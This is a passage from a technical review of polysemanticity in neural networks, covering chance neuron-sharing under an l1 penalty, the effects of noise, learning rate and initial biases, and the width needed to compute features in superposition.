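Lecomte and colleagues drop a factor of 4 from the first two terms, which only rescales λ and the unit of time.

The first term, called the feature benefit, lengthens Wᵢ when it is shorter than 1 by multiplying all its weights by the same factor. The second term, interference, pushes Wᵢ away from any other direction less than 90 degrees from it. Directions at larger angles don't push it, because the output ReLU has already removed their effect. The third term, regularization, comes from the l1 penalty and moves every nonzero weight toward zero at the same speed λ.

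### From many neurons to one

Leaving interference aside for now, the size of a single weight changes at the rate (1 − |Wᵢ|²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ. The growth is proportional to the weight, but the shrinkage is the same for every weight. They balance when the weight's size is

λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²)

Weights above this threshold grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. Suppose λ = 0.001 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.99, so the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.002, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.0005.

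The penalty cancels out of the difference between two weights, so the gap between them grows at a rate of (1 − |Wᵢ|²) times the gap. Training therefore multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, which keeps the weights in the same order. Without interference, the neuron that starts with the largest weight also ends with the largest weight.

The threshold rises as weights vanish. The length of Wᵢ quickly settles near the value at which the feature benefit offsets the penalty, where 1 − |Wᵢ|² is about λ‖Wᵢ‖₁. Putting this into the formula gives a threshold of about 1/‖Wᵢ‖₁. If m′ weights are still nonzero and similar in size, each is about 1/√m′ and their sum is about √m′, so the threshold is also about 1/√m′. It always lies near the typical size of the surviving weights. The smaller weights fall below it and vanish, which reduces the sum and raises the threshold to the level of the next smallest.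 The process ends when a single weight is left, slightly below 1.

When m′ weights remain, gaps grow at a relative rate of about λ√m′, so removing a sizable fraction of the weights takes a time of about 1/(λ√m′). Removal therefore slows as fewer weights remain, and most of the time goes to the last few, which take about 1/λ. The whole process takes a time of order 1/λ, however many neurons the layer has.

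Lecomte and colleagues find that the number of nonzero weights stays near m at first and then falls as 1/(λt)². For m = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001, the number changes little for the first few hundred units of time. Up to constant factors, 10,000 nonzero weights should remain at t = 1,000, 100 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000.

They compared these predictions with a simulation at the same settings. The code, which vlecomte published as *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, tracks the weights of a single feature. It starts with the absolute values of 100,000 random weights, since signs don't matter without interference. At each step, it applies the feature benefit and the penalty and deletes any weight that reaches zero. It stops when one weight is left.

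### Benign and malign collisions

When the network has many features, interference between them could disturb this process at two stages. Early in training, each feature's direction is spread over all m neurons, and the dot product of two directions is a random number of order 1/√m. The squares of the positive dot products add up to a total interference of order n/m on each feature, while the feature benefit is of order 1. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that the feature benefit dominates as long as m is at least n.

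This holds only up to constant factors, which matter when m is close to n. With m = n, interference starts out weaker than the feature benefit only if |Wᵢ|² is below 2/3. With the starting length of 0.9 in the simulation code, interference would be about twice as strong as the feature benefit. But it fades quickly, because the positive overlaps between pairs of directions shrink exponentially within a time of order 1. The penalty takes much longer to have its effect, a time of order 1/λ.

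Interference becomes important again late in training, when each direction has only a few nonzero weights left. Two directions may then overlap on a single neuron k, and their dot product is Wᵢₖ times Wⱼₖ. The effect of this interference depends on the signs of the two weights.

If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0. The weights then exert no force on each other, so one can grow to about 1 and the other to about −1. The neuron then represents both features, as in the earlier example of two features on one axis. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

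If the signs are the same, each feature causes an error in the other's output, and both weights shrink. The force on each weight is its own size times the square of the other's. For weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the larger one shrinks at a rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the smaller one at 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. If no other force acted, the difference of their squares would stay at 0.39, so the larger weight would still be about 0.62 when the smaller one reached zero. The feature benefit can then increase it again. Weights of equal size would both fall to zero. This is a malign collision, and it leaves the neuron with at most one of the two features. A feature that loses its weight on that neuron still has weights on other neurons, and one of those takes over.

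Since signs are random, half of all collisions should be benign. The chance that two given features end up sharing a neuron is therefore 1/2m, and the expected number of shared neurons is

n²/4m

### The experiment and what it confirms

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with n = 256 features and widths from m = 256 to m = 4,096, and counted the polysemantic neurons at the end. The count fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate as well. The formula predicts:

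| Neurons | Colliding pairs at the start | Shared neurons at the end | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |

With as many neurons as features, a quarter of the neurons should be shared and another quarter should represent nothing. With 16 times as many neurons as features, about four shared neurons remain.

The formula works at m = 256, which is a little surprising because several features often collide on the same neuron there. Features that lose a malign collision move to other neurons, where they can end up sharing a neuron with a feature of the opposite sign. If they disappeared instead, and the remaining features stayed with their first neurons, only about 40 neurons would hold a feature on each sign.

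Each neuron has a positive and a negative side, so a layer of m neurons has 2m places, each with room for one feature. If n features fill these places at random, the expected number of neurons with both sides filled is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2). For 256 features, this is 63.9 with 256 neurons and 4.0 with 4,096, both almost exactly n²/4m.

The argument relies heavily on the experiment, because only part of it is proved. Lecomte and colleagues prove how the weights of a single feature become sparse when there is no interference, given reasonable assumptions about the starting weights. They argue informally that interference is weak early on, that benign collisions persist, and that malign ones end with a weight at zero. This informal argument assumes that interference is "probably" too weak to revive a weight that the penalty has already removed. They have no theory of how all three forces act together.

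They can't yet predict how often the largest starting weight stays the largest. Malign collisions can prevent this, and the outcome is unclear when the two colliding weights differ a lot in size. They suggest studying the limit in which the penalty is extremely weak. Interference would then remove all positive overlaps before the penalty had much effect, which should make the mathematics easier.

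The agreement with n²/4m suggests that the gaps in the theory don't change the total much, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence for each step of the theory, since counting places gives the same total from different assumptions.

### Equal losses

After training, every feature has a single nonzero weight of size w, just below 1, and adds (1 − w²)² + λw to the loss. A second feature whose weight on the same neuron has the opposite sign adds the same amount, and the interference term between them is zero. A network with 64 shared neurons therefore has exactly the same loss as one with none.

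The capacity of each shared feature is only 0.5, and the layer has unused dimensions that could raise it to 1. Using those dimensions to separate the two features wouldn't lower the loss here, because the features are never active together.

There are also far more ways to arrange the features with sharing than without. If the features fill the 2m places at random, the chance that no neuron is shared is about 2 percent with 4,096 neurons and less than one in 10⁷⁵ with 256. Gradient descent can therefore end up with sharing without favoring it, just by reaching one of the many equally good solutions.

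Lecomte and colleagues suggest that incidental sharing could, in some circumstances, leave a network stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change improves even though a better one exists. This can happen only when sharing makes the network worse. Benign collisions in their own model can't cause it, because the resulting state is as good as any other.

### Features that are active together

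Two features can share a neuron without increasing the loss only because no training input contains more than one feature. A commenter on the post thought the result was probably very sensitive to this. If each feature were active independently with a probability that wasn't too small, some inputs would contain both features of a shared pair. The commenter expected polysemanticity to then fall sharply, probably to zero with high enough probabilities and long enough training.

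Lecomte agreed that the result depends on the assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. He expected the race between neurons to turn out the same way in most cases, and agreed that someone should test it. The commenter found this plausible but wanted an experiment that varies how often features co-occur, which the post doesn't include.

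Suppose each feature is on, at strength 1, with probability p, independently of the others, and is otherwise off. If two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, they cancel when both are on, so the hidden activation and both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. This happens on a fraction p² of inputs, so each shared pair adds about 2p² to the average error. With 256 features, 256 neurons and p = 0.01, the 64 shared pairs add 0.0128 in total, about half a percent of the 2.56 error of a network that always returns zero.

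Sharing a neuron raises the loss only slightly, but separating the pair would now lower it. Gradient descent may not be able to do this once the penalty has settled each feature on one neuron. Call the features A and B, and suppose another neuron is empty. To move there, B needs a weight on that neuron, and this weight has to start at some small size δ. It adds λδ to the penalty whenever B is active, or pλδ on average. It also makes B's output slightly more than 0 when both features are on, but the output rises by at most δ², so the average benefit is at most about 2p²δ².

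For small δ, the added penalty is larger than the benefit, because δ² shrinks much faster than δ. The new weight can grow only if it already exceeds a threshold of at least λ/4p, which is 0.00025 for λ = 0.00001 and p = 0.01. The weight starts at exactly zero, so gradients alone can't bring it to this threshold, and the two features keep sharing a neuron although a better solution exists. This is the kind of local optimum that Lecomte and colleagues had in mind. Without the penalty there would be no threshold, and any tiny weight on the empty neuron would grow.

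The barrier is also low in this example, and the pair may never reach it. Earlier in training, A and B still have nonzero weights on other neurons, and errors on inputs with both features can shift B toward one of those neurons. These errors shrink a shared weight at a relative rate of order p, while the penalty separates the last few competing weights at a relative rate of order λ. If p is much larger than λ, the errors should drive A and B apart before the penalty fixes them on the same neuron, which supports the commenter. If p is much smaller than λ, the penalty acts first and the sharing should survive, as Lecomte expected.

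By this estimate, the answer depends on how often features co-occur relative to the strength of the penalty. With the simulation's λ, the commenter's argument would hold even for features that are active on one input in a thousand. The estimate is rough, though, and considers only one pair of features at a time.

Co-occurrence can also cause sharing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that do dictionary learning on a layer's activations. Their units become polysemantic because features are often active together, even if the features are not positively correlated. A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct activations accurately with a limited code, and one unit for two features that often appear together can use less of that code than two units would.

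In this different kind of sharing, the features push the neuron in the same direction. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, only one feature is active at a time, and a same-sign pair only causes errors. The commenter's prediction may therefore hold for opposite-sign pairs but fail for polysemanticity overall, if the layer is under strong enough pressure to keep few neurons active.

### Hidden layers with a ReLU

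The other special condition is that the hidden layer is linear, so its neurons can have negative activations. If a hidden neuron had its own ReLU, a feature with a negative weight would not activate it.

Two features can share a ReLU neuron only if both raise its activation, which in this model is a malign collision. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer and changing nothing else should therefore make every collision push one of the features out, leaving each neuron with at most one. Katta asked for a test of this, a demonstration of incidental polysemanticity with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features.

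Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that l1 penalties are not very common and are not the main reason that modern networks have privileged bases. A ReLU, a more common reason, also removes the negative side of the neuron. The model has both a privileged basis and two usable signs only because the l1 penalty creates the basis without removing the negative side. Noise in the hidden layer, another cause they name, also requires no ReLU there.

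They propose that sharing could be benign for reasons other than sign. For example, two features that share a neuron might never occur in the same context, and the network could use the context to distinguish them. A neuron could respond to one word in legal texts and a different word in recipes without doing harm if other neurons represented the type of text. They sketch a toy model of this in a working note. This mechanism would allow two features to share a ReLU neuron with the same sign, but the experiment in the post doesn't cover this case.

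*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) contains a theorem about the effect of random starting weights in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The hidden weights start small and random, and the output weights start at zero. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. How each neuron's direction changes then depends mainly on the data and its random starting direction, and the neuron specializes. The result holds for the early phase of training, in the limit of very small starting weights.

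In that setting, chance decides what each neuron comes to represent, whereas in the model of Lecomte and colleagues it decides which neuron each feature ends up on. If several neurons specialize independently, two may settle on the same feature, which wastes a neuron but doesn't make either polysemantic. If several features settle independently, two may land on the same neuron, making it polysemantic. It is not obvious which description better fits the hidden layers of a large network, since their neurons stop being independent as training goes on.

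Extra neurons help in both cases, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, with enough neurons, the random starting weights of a sparse autoencoder give every feature a distinct neuron that is strongly aligned with it and only weakly aligned with all the others. For m neurons and n features, in suitable units, each such neuron's alignment with its own feature is at least about √(2 ln(m/n)), and its alignment with any other feature is at most about 2√(ln n). The first exceeds the second once m is larger than about n³.

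For 256 features, this is about 17 million neurons, compared with the 65,536 at which the collision count drops to one half. The collision count measures only how often two features have the same strongest neuron, while the proof guarantees that each feature has its own neuron with which no other feature is more strongly aligned. The proof's bound covers the worst case, so it may require many more neurons than are needed. Even when every feature has such a neuron, ordinary training won't necessarily put the feature there.

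## How noise, learning rate and initial biases change the amount of sharing

Chance collisions leave neurons shared only if something concentrates each feature on a single neuron, as the l1 penalty does in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. Few large networks have such a penalty, so the mechanism would matter more if something common had the same effect. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* suggests that noise in the neurons could.

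Noise here means random disturbances to neurons' activations during training. Engineers often add it deliberately, for instance through dropout, because it helps networks perform well on new data. Whether noise concentrates features on a few neurons or spreads them over many depends on the type of noise and the number of spare neurons in the layer.

### What noise adds to the loss

Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, calculated how much noise in the hidden layer adds to the squared error of an autoencoder with a linear output. If the noise averages zero and is independent across neurons, it adds

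Σₖ Vₖ|vₖ|²

where Vₖ is the variance of the noise at neuron k and vₖ is the list of weights that lead from that neuron to the outputs.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 100 features, with orthogonal feature directions of length 1 and the same weights for reading the features out. Every vₖ then has length 1, whether each feature has its own neuron or all features spread over all neurons. The added error is just the total variance of the noise. With one feature active at strength 1, three kinds of noise give:

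| Noise at a neuron with activation a | Added error if the feature has its own neuron | Added error if it spreads evenly over 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout of 20 percent (variance 0.16a²) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance 0.01 times the size of a | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Of the kinds of noise Poole and colleagues analyze, only noise whose variance is proportional to a neuron's activation favors using few neurons. The error it adds is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, so it acts as an l1 penalty. They note that neurons in the cortex have roughly this kind of noise, and they expect it to force many activations to zero. In their formula, the error added by fixed-size noise depends only on the weights, so that noise acts as weight decay.

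If there are spare neurons, each feature can have four to itself, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The added error from dropout then falls to a quarter, and the error from the last kind of noise falls to a half. Noise therefore favors spreading each feature over several neurons, although features still don't have to share neurons.

### The shape of the noise

Only the variance of the noise matters when the outputs are linear. If they pass through a ReLU, as in the toy autoencoder, the shape of the noise distribution matters too.

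Suppose an inactive feature's readout is −0.5, because its direction points partly away from that of the active feature, and the noise at each neuron is either +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. If the inactive feature has a weight of 1 on a single neuron, the noise moves its readout to 0 or −1. The ReLU turns both into 0, so there is no error. If the feature has weights of 0.5 on four neurons, the noise at each neuron shifts its readout by ±0.25. On one input in 16, all four shifts are positive and the readout reaches 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.016, so the error is lower when the feature uses one neuron.

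Rare, large noise reverses this. If the noise is +2 or −2 on one input in 16 and 0 otherwise, its variance is the same as before, but the average squared error is 0.070 with one neuron and 0.038 with four.

The kurtosis of the noise is 1 in the first case and 16 in the second, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A sum of independent disturbances is closer to Gaussian than each one alone, so spreading a feature over several neurons makes the tails of the noise heavier in the first case and lighter in the second. Gaussian noise of equal size at every neuron keeps its shape however the feature spreads, so it favors neither layout. These results assume that the readout is below zero. Above zero, the two non-Gaussian noises favor the opposite layouts, but interference removes most positive overlaps early in training.

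Light-tailed noise can therefore replace the l1 penalty in a layer like the one Lecomte and colleagues studied. Once the noise has concentrated each feature on one neuron, some features can share a neuron by chance, as they do with the penalty.

### Noise in front of a ReLU

Most networks have a nonlinearity in their hidden layers, where even Gaussian noise can make activations sparse. Poole and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons each, adding dropout, Gaussian noise or noise that grew with the activation. With all three types of noise, each neuron was active on fewer inputs, and fewer neurons were active on each input, than in a network without noise.

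*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) explains this for input noise, which reaches a neuron before its ReLU. If the neuron's value before the ReLU is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output averages 0.04 when it should be 0. If the value is −0.5, almost no noise gets through. Training on noisy inputs therefore favors neurons that stay well below zero on most inputs and rise well above it on the rest. It also favors neurons with different, specialized weights, because the noise in their activations is less correlated. The paper also reports errors in some formulas of the 2014 paper, including the one for input noise, and Poole and colleagues confirmed them. The formula for hidden noise with a linear output is exact.

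Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 10,000 ReLU neurons to remove noise from image embeddings produced by another network. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each image, and the neurons' biases became negative. No neuron became permanently inactive. When they trained a network with noise first and then without it, its activations stayed sparse, and its final performance suffered only at the highest noise levels.

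Noise is said to cause polysemanticity, but training with noise has also been suggested as a possible way to remove it. These claims are compatible because they use different baselines. If every feature starts out spread over all the neurons, concentrating each on a few neurons removes nearly all the sharing. Compared with a layout that gives each feature its own neuron, the few collisions that remain are extra sharing. In the collision model with 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about four neurons end up shared, compared with all 4,096 in a fully spread-out layout. Noise could cause the sharing in those four neurons and still reduce sharing overall.

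### Sharing as protection against noise

Sharing can also help a network withstand noise. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat a layer as a channel that passes information about the input on to later layers. They calculate that, without noise, the best code needs only about p dimensions for a feature that is active with probability p, or 20 features per dimension at p = 0.05. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues come fairly close to this, except in certain layouts where they tend to get stuck.

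A code that dense has no redundancy to make up for losses. If dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each layer, a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ of the information survives N layers, which is 11 percent for D = 0.2 and N = 10. A code with error correction can restore in each layer what the previous one lost, so the network can carry a fraction 1 − D, here 80 percent, through any number of layers. Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep network on a simple task that required this and found that the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth.

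Sharing neurons between features can help a network correct errors. Suppose three neurons represent two features with strengths a and b, and their activations are a, b and a + b. If any one neuron drops out, later layers can still recover both strengths from the other two, provided they can tell which neuron is missing. The polysemantic third neuron makes this recovery possible. Without sharing, the same protection would take four neurons, two for each feature.

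In an error-correcting code, a feature survives the failure of any one neuron. After a collision, the shared neuron is the only one that carries either feature, so both are lost if it fails. Protective sharing also lowers the loss during noisy training, and more noise should produce more of it, while a collision is an accident that doesn't help the network. This account quantifies the redundancy hypothesis that Bereska and Gavves list.

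Marshall and Kirchner look for redundancy in the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. These measure how much a layer's activations vary along each of several orthogonal directions, ordered from most variable to least. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variation, so the eigenvalues fall off quickly. In an autoencoder trained on small photographs, more dropout generally made them fall faster. In GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the eigenvalues fell slowly in every layer, which by this measure suggests little redundancy.

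The evidence is weaker than the theory. Poole and colleagues found the opposite in their digit classifier, where noise, including dropout, spread the variation more evenly over the directions. Both results may be right, since the networks and tasks were different, but then noise doesn't always produce redundancy. The eigenvalues also give no information about single neurons, because rotating a layer's activations leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. A fast decay is therefore evidence of redundancy in the layer as a whole, but that redundancy may not involve shared neurons.

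### Equal loss with different amounts of sharing

Training can also change the amount of sharing without any noise or penalty. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) demonstrates this most clearly. It uses a network with a hidden ReLU layer that has more neurons than there are features, the combination that Katta later asked Lecomte and colleagues to test.

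The experiment uses 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so an average input has eight active features. Each active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, which are the network's only input. The network has 1,024 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer, and must reconstruct the original 512 strengths. The feature directions overlap heavily in the 64-dimensional input, so the network must distinguish features that are present from those that only appear to be because of interference.

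To measure monosemanticity, they switch on one feature at a time at strength 1 and record how strongly each neuron responds. A neuron's score is its largest response divided by the sum of its responses to all features:

r = maxⱼ hⱼ / Σⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the neuron's response to feature j, with negative responses counted as zero in the sum. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, one that responds equally to two scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. It is also strict, since a neuron whose responses to two features are 1 and 0.01 scores 0.990 and does not qualify.

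They then trained the same network with different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights). The losses were almost identical, at most slightly better at higher rates, but the number of monosemantic neurons varied widely. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

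For the features with two neurons, the second neuron lets the network estimate strong activations more accurately, rather than acting as a backup. A single ReLU neuron can bend the output only once, and the network uses that bend to filter out weak readouts, which are probably interference. The second neuron adds another bend, which the network can use to fit strong activations.

The same network reached the same loss with far less sharing, so most of the sharing at low learning rates was unnecessary. It is incidental in the broad sense that training produced it and the number of neurons did not require it. But it doesn't look like the result of chance collisions, because a collision puts two features on one neuron and these neurons responded to most of the features at once. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons compute. The experiment also varied the learning rate,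 so it shows that which solution the network reaches depends on how training proceeds, but it doesn't trace the solution to particular initial weights.

Jermyn and colleagues believe, with little confidence, that the solutions are separate basins, meaning training could not move between them without passing through a higher loss. If an equal-loss path connected them, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss settled. The number does keep rising when some features are much rarer than others, but they suspect that the network is still learning the rarest features in those cases, which hardly affects the loss. A count of monosemantic neurons can therefore depend on when training stops.

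These results are from 2022 and come from small networks with artificial features. Newer theory has not settled how far such findings extend. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still describes the settings in which Lecomte and colleagues established chance sharing as stylized, but notes that they also observed it in trained models. Shi and colleagues also warn that having spare neurons isn't enough to determine where the mixing comes from.

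### Starting with every neuron off

The monosemantic neurons in these networks had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold. Suppose a neuron's weighted input is 0.9 when feature A is active alone and 0.15 when any one of 20 other features is. With a bias of 0, its score is 0.9/3.9, or 0.23. With a bias of −0.3, it responds to A at 0.6 and to none of the others, so its score is 1.

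Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases near −1. A neuron's weighted input at the start is typically about √p, or 0.125 for features active on one input in 64, so a bias of −1 keeps every neuron off. The network then has no gradient and can't learn, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moves the biases toward zero until some neurons begin to respond.

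The neurons whose weights best match some input respond first, and training can then strengthen the match while the threshold still blocks weaker responses. This is probably why the network ends up in a monosemantic solution, though the paper's own argument rests mainly on the observed link between negative biases and monosemantic neurons. The decay was turned off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

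With this start, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with similar loss. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√p. Below that threshold, 30 to 50 percent of the neurons were monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. With a bias closer to zero, the number dropped quickly. GeLU neurons worked well only with starting biases close to −1, because the GeLU curve has a scale of its own.

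An l1 penalty on the activations, at a well-chosen strength, gave results similar to those from adjusting the starting bias. A penalty that was too strong hurt performance, and one that was too weak left more neurons polysemantic. The penalty changes which solutions have the lowest loss, while the starting bias only changes which of the existing solutions training reaches. The penalty also reduces sharing here, because without it the neurons would respond to most features.

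Lecomte and colleagues' formula would predict about 64 neurons with two features each in a layer with 512 features and 1,024 neurons. But in the most monosemantic networks of Jermyn and colleagues, nearly every feature has its own neuron. This fits the argument that a ReLU in the hidden layer rules out benign collisions, though the comparison is not a clean test because the compressed input and the biases also differ from the earlier model.

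The effect of negative initial biases on the loss depended on the width of the layer. With 16 to 128 neurons, networks that started with negative and zero biases had indistinguishable losses. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases, which were more monosemantic, had slightly higher losses, and with more than 512 they had slightly lower ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity helps a network perform its task when it has too few neurons. They also claim that their method makes networks with fewer neurons than features more monosemantic without increasing the loss, but this is true only if one ignores the slightly higher losses at the middle widths.

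Wider layers also take more computation to run. Removing a random set of the connections was meant to offset this, but even modest removal raised the loss so much that a narrower network with all its connections did better for the same amount of computation.

### Sharing that spare neurons don't remove

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to most features. With 64 input dimensions, the group had exactly 65 neurons at every learning rate. It had 33 neurons with 32 input dimensions and about 130 with 128. The collision formula predicts close to 65 shared neurons, but the match is a coincidence because the formula doesn't depend on the input dimension.

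These neurons are useful for every feature. A weak readout is probably interference, but it might be real, so the best guess for a feature's strength is slightly above zero. The monosemantic neurons return zero for any strength below about 0.4. The shared neurons raise each output in proportion to the feature's strength, by between 0.09 and 0.16 per unit. Their positive biases keep them away from the point where the ReLU cuts off, so together they behave almost like a linear layer. A linear map from 64 inputs needs no more than 64 neurons, however many features there are, which explains why the group has about 64 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why it always has slightly more.

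A neuron without a threshold can hardly avoid responding to many features here, because 512 feature directions overlap in 64 input dimensions and no weighted sum of the inputs picks out just one. The narrow input causes this sharing, rather than chance or a shortage of neurons.

The task also matters. Jermyn and colleagues got much the same results when networks had to recover a different random compression of the features. But when they trained networks with 2,048 neurons to return the absolute values of features that could be negative, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. The polysemantic ones were therefore stuck in worse solutions, as Lecomte and colleagues later suggested could happen. Making networks monosemantic on this task took a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases, as well as starting the biases at −1, presumably because the harder task takes longer to learn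 and the biases otherwise rise too far first.

The number of features active at once also limits how many neurons are monosemantic. With 512 features and 64 input dimensions, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked when each feature was active on about one input in 32, or 16 active features at a time. It then fell smoothly as features became more frequent. With about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost none of the layer's 1,024 neurons were monosemantic. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that this happens because there are too few input dimensions to recover the features exactly. Exact recovery requires at least on the order of k ln(1/p) dimensions, where k is the number of active features and p is the probability that a feature is active. With fewer dimensions, the network can only approximate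 the features, and it does so with neurons that each respond to many of them.

Very rare features also led to fewer monosemantic neurons, but for a different reason. Each feature appears so seldom that the network learns slowly, and the biases have moved most of the way back to zero before it has learned much. Slowing the decay of the biases brought back many of the monosemantic neurons but required longer training.

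## Whether computing with features forces neurons to be shared

Most of the networks discussed so far only have to return the features they receive. The hidden layers of a language model also have to produce new features from old ones, such as by combining "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" into "this text is a French recipe". If computing a feature takes more neurons than storing one, a layer could run short of neurons well before its features outnumber its dimensions.

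### The absolute value of a signed feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues compare the two tasks using features whose strength x can be negative. Storing x takes one dimension of a linear layer, because one number can carry both signs. Producing its absolute value takes a nonlinearity, and with ReLU neurons it takes two of them:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Without sharing, 40 dimensions can therefore store 40 signed features, but 40 ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values of only 20.

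A ReLU in the hidden layer is merely an obstacle when the task is storage. Networks trained to return their input avoid it by learning positive biases that keep the hidden neurons in their linear range. This doesn't work when the task is to compute absolute values, because a linear layer can't compute them.

Elhage and colleagues first trained a network with three features and six neurons, and it learned to use one neuron for each sign of each feature. They then gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons, made each feature 20 percent less important than the one before, and varied how often features were active. When each feature was active on 30 percent of inputs or more, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly shared, and at 0.1 percent, all neurons were heavily shared. Between those two frequencies, the neurons for the most important features stayed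 monosemantic. Many shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so a researcher who looked only at their strongest activations would mistake them for monosemantic neurons.

Some of these networks contained a pair of neurons that reduced the error from sharing. Suppose one neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but an output of 4 instead of 0 for B. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and an error of only 0.25 for A. Nearly all the interference is from A to B. A second neuron responds to A and pushes B's output far below zero, and the ReLU on the output turns the result into 0. This leaves a small error in A when B is active and a larger error in B when both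 are active. The method depends on the output ReLU, which some of the later experiments leave out.

### How many neurons the theory asks for

In theory, if only a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store d′ features in a number of dimensions proportional to log d′, with each feature readable to a fixed accuracy. This is possible because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

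Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing takes far more. Their features are either on or off, and the task is a list of d′ pairwise ANDs, such as "A and B" or "C and F". The list can be any list, in any order, and the same architecture must be able to handle all of them by changing only its weights. Different lists therefore need different weights. Since d′ ANDs can appear in d′! orders, the weights must contain at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is of order d′ log d′. A layer that maps m neurons to m neurons has m² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight

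m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′)

For a million ANDs, log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a single layer with eight bits per weight needs at least 1,520 neurons. That is much more than log₂ of a million, which is about 20, but hundreds of times fewer than one neuron per AND.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √d′ log d′ and a fixed number of layers. In its simplest part, each AND gets a random set of neurons. Each of the AND's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so the neurons reach 1 only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap, which causes stray activations, but averaging over a set dilutes them and a threshold removes the rest. This works when each input feeds only a few ANDs, and the construction handles inputs that feed more ANDs differently.

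In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compute the ANDs of all pairs of n features at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are on. To read off "A and B", they average the activations of the neurons connected to both A and B.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. There are 499,500 pairs of features, and each pair shares about 100 neurons. When features A and B are both on, all the neurons they share have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. When A and another feature C are on instead, only those neurons that also connect to C respond, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. Each neuron connects to about 100 features and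 responds to any of the nearly 5,000 pairs among them, so every neuron is highly polysemantic.

| Task | Width | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store d′ features | Order log d′ | Fixed number active at once |
| Any ordered list of d′ ANDs, lower bound | Order √(d′ log d′) | Two active inputs, fixed depth and bits per weight; allows errors on a fraction of test inputs |
| Same task, construction by Adler and Shavit | Order √d′ log d′ | At most two active inputs, no errors |
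| All pairs of n features, each with its own input | Order (log n)⁸/ε² | Fixed number active, every AND readable to within ε |
| All pairs of n features, overlapping inputs | Order √n/ε², times powers of log n | Same |
| Deep circuits with n features per layer, at most s active | Order n^(2/3)s², times powers of log n | Correct on nearly all inputs, with error-correcting layers in between |

The widths for all pairs are below Adler and Shavit's lower bound but don't contradict it because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. The bound is for an architecture that must be able to compute any list, while "all pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a list. A network that computes only one particular function may need fewer neurons than the bound. Hänni and colleagues also count width differently from Adler and Shavit, leaving out the weights that read off each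 AND.

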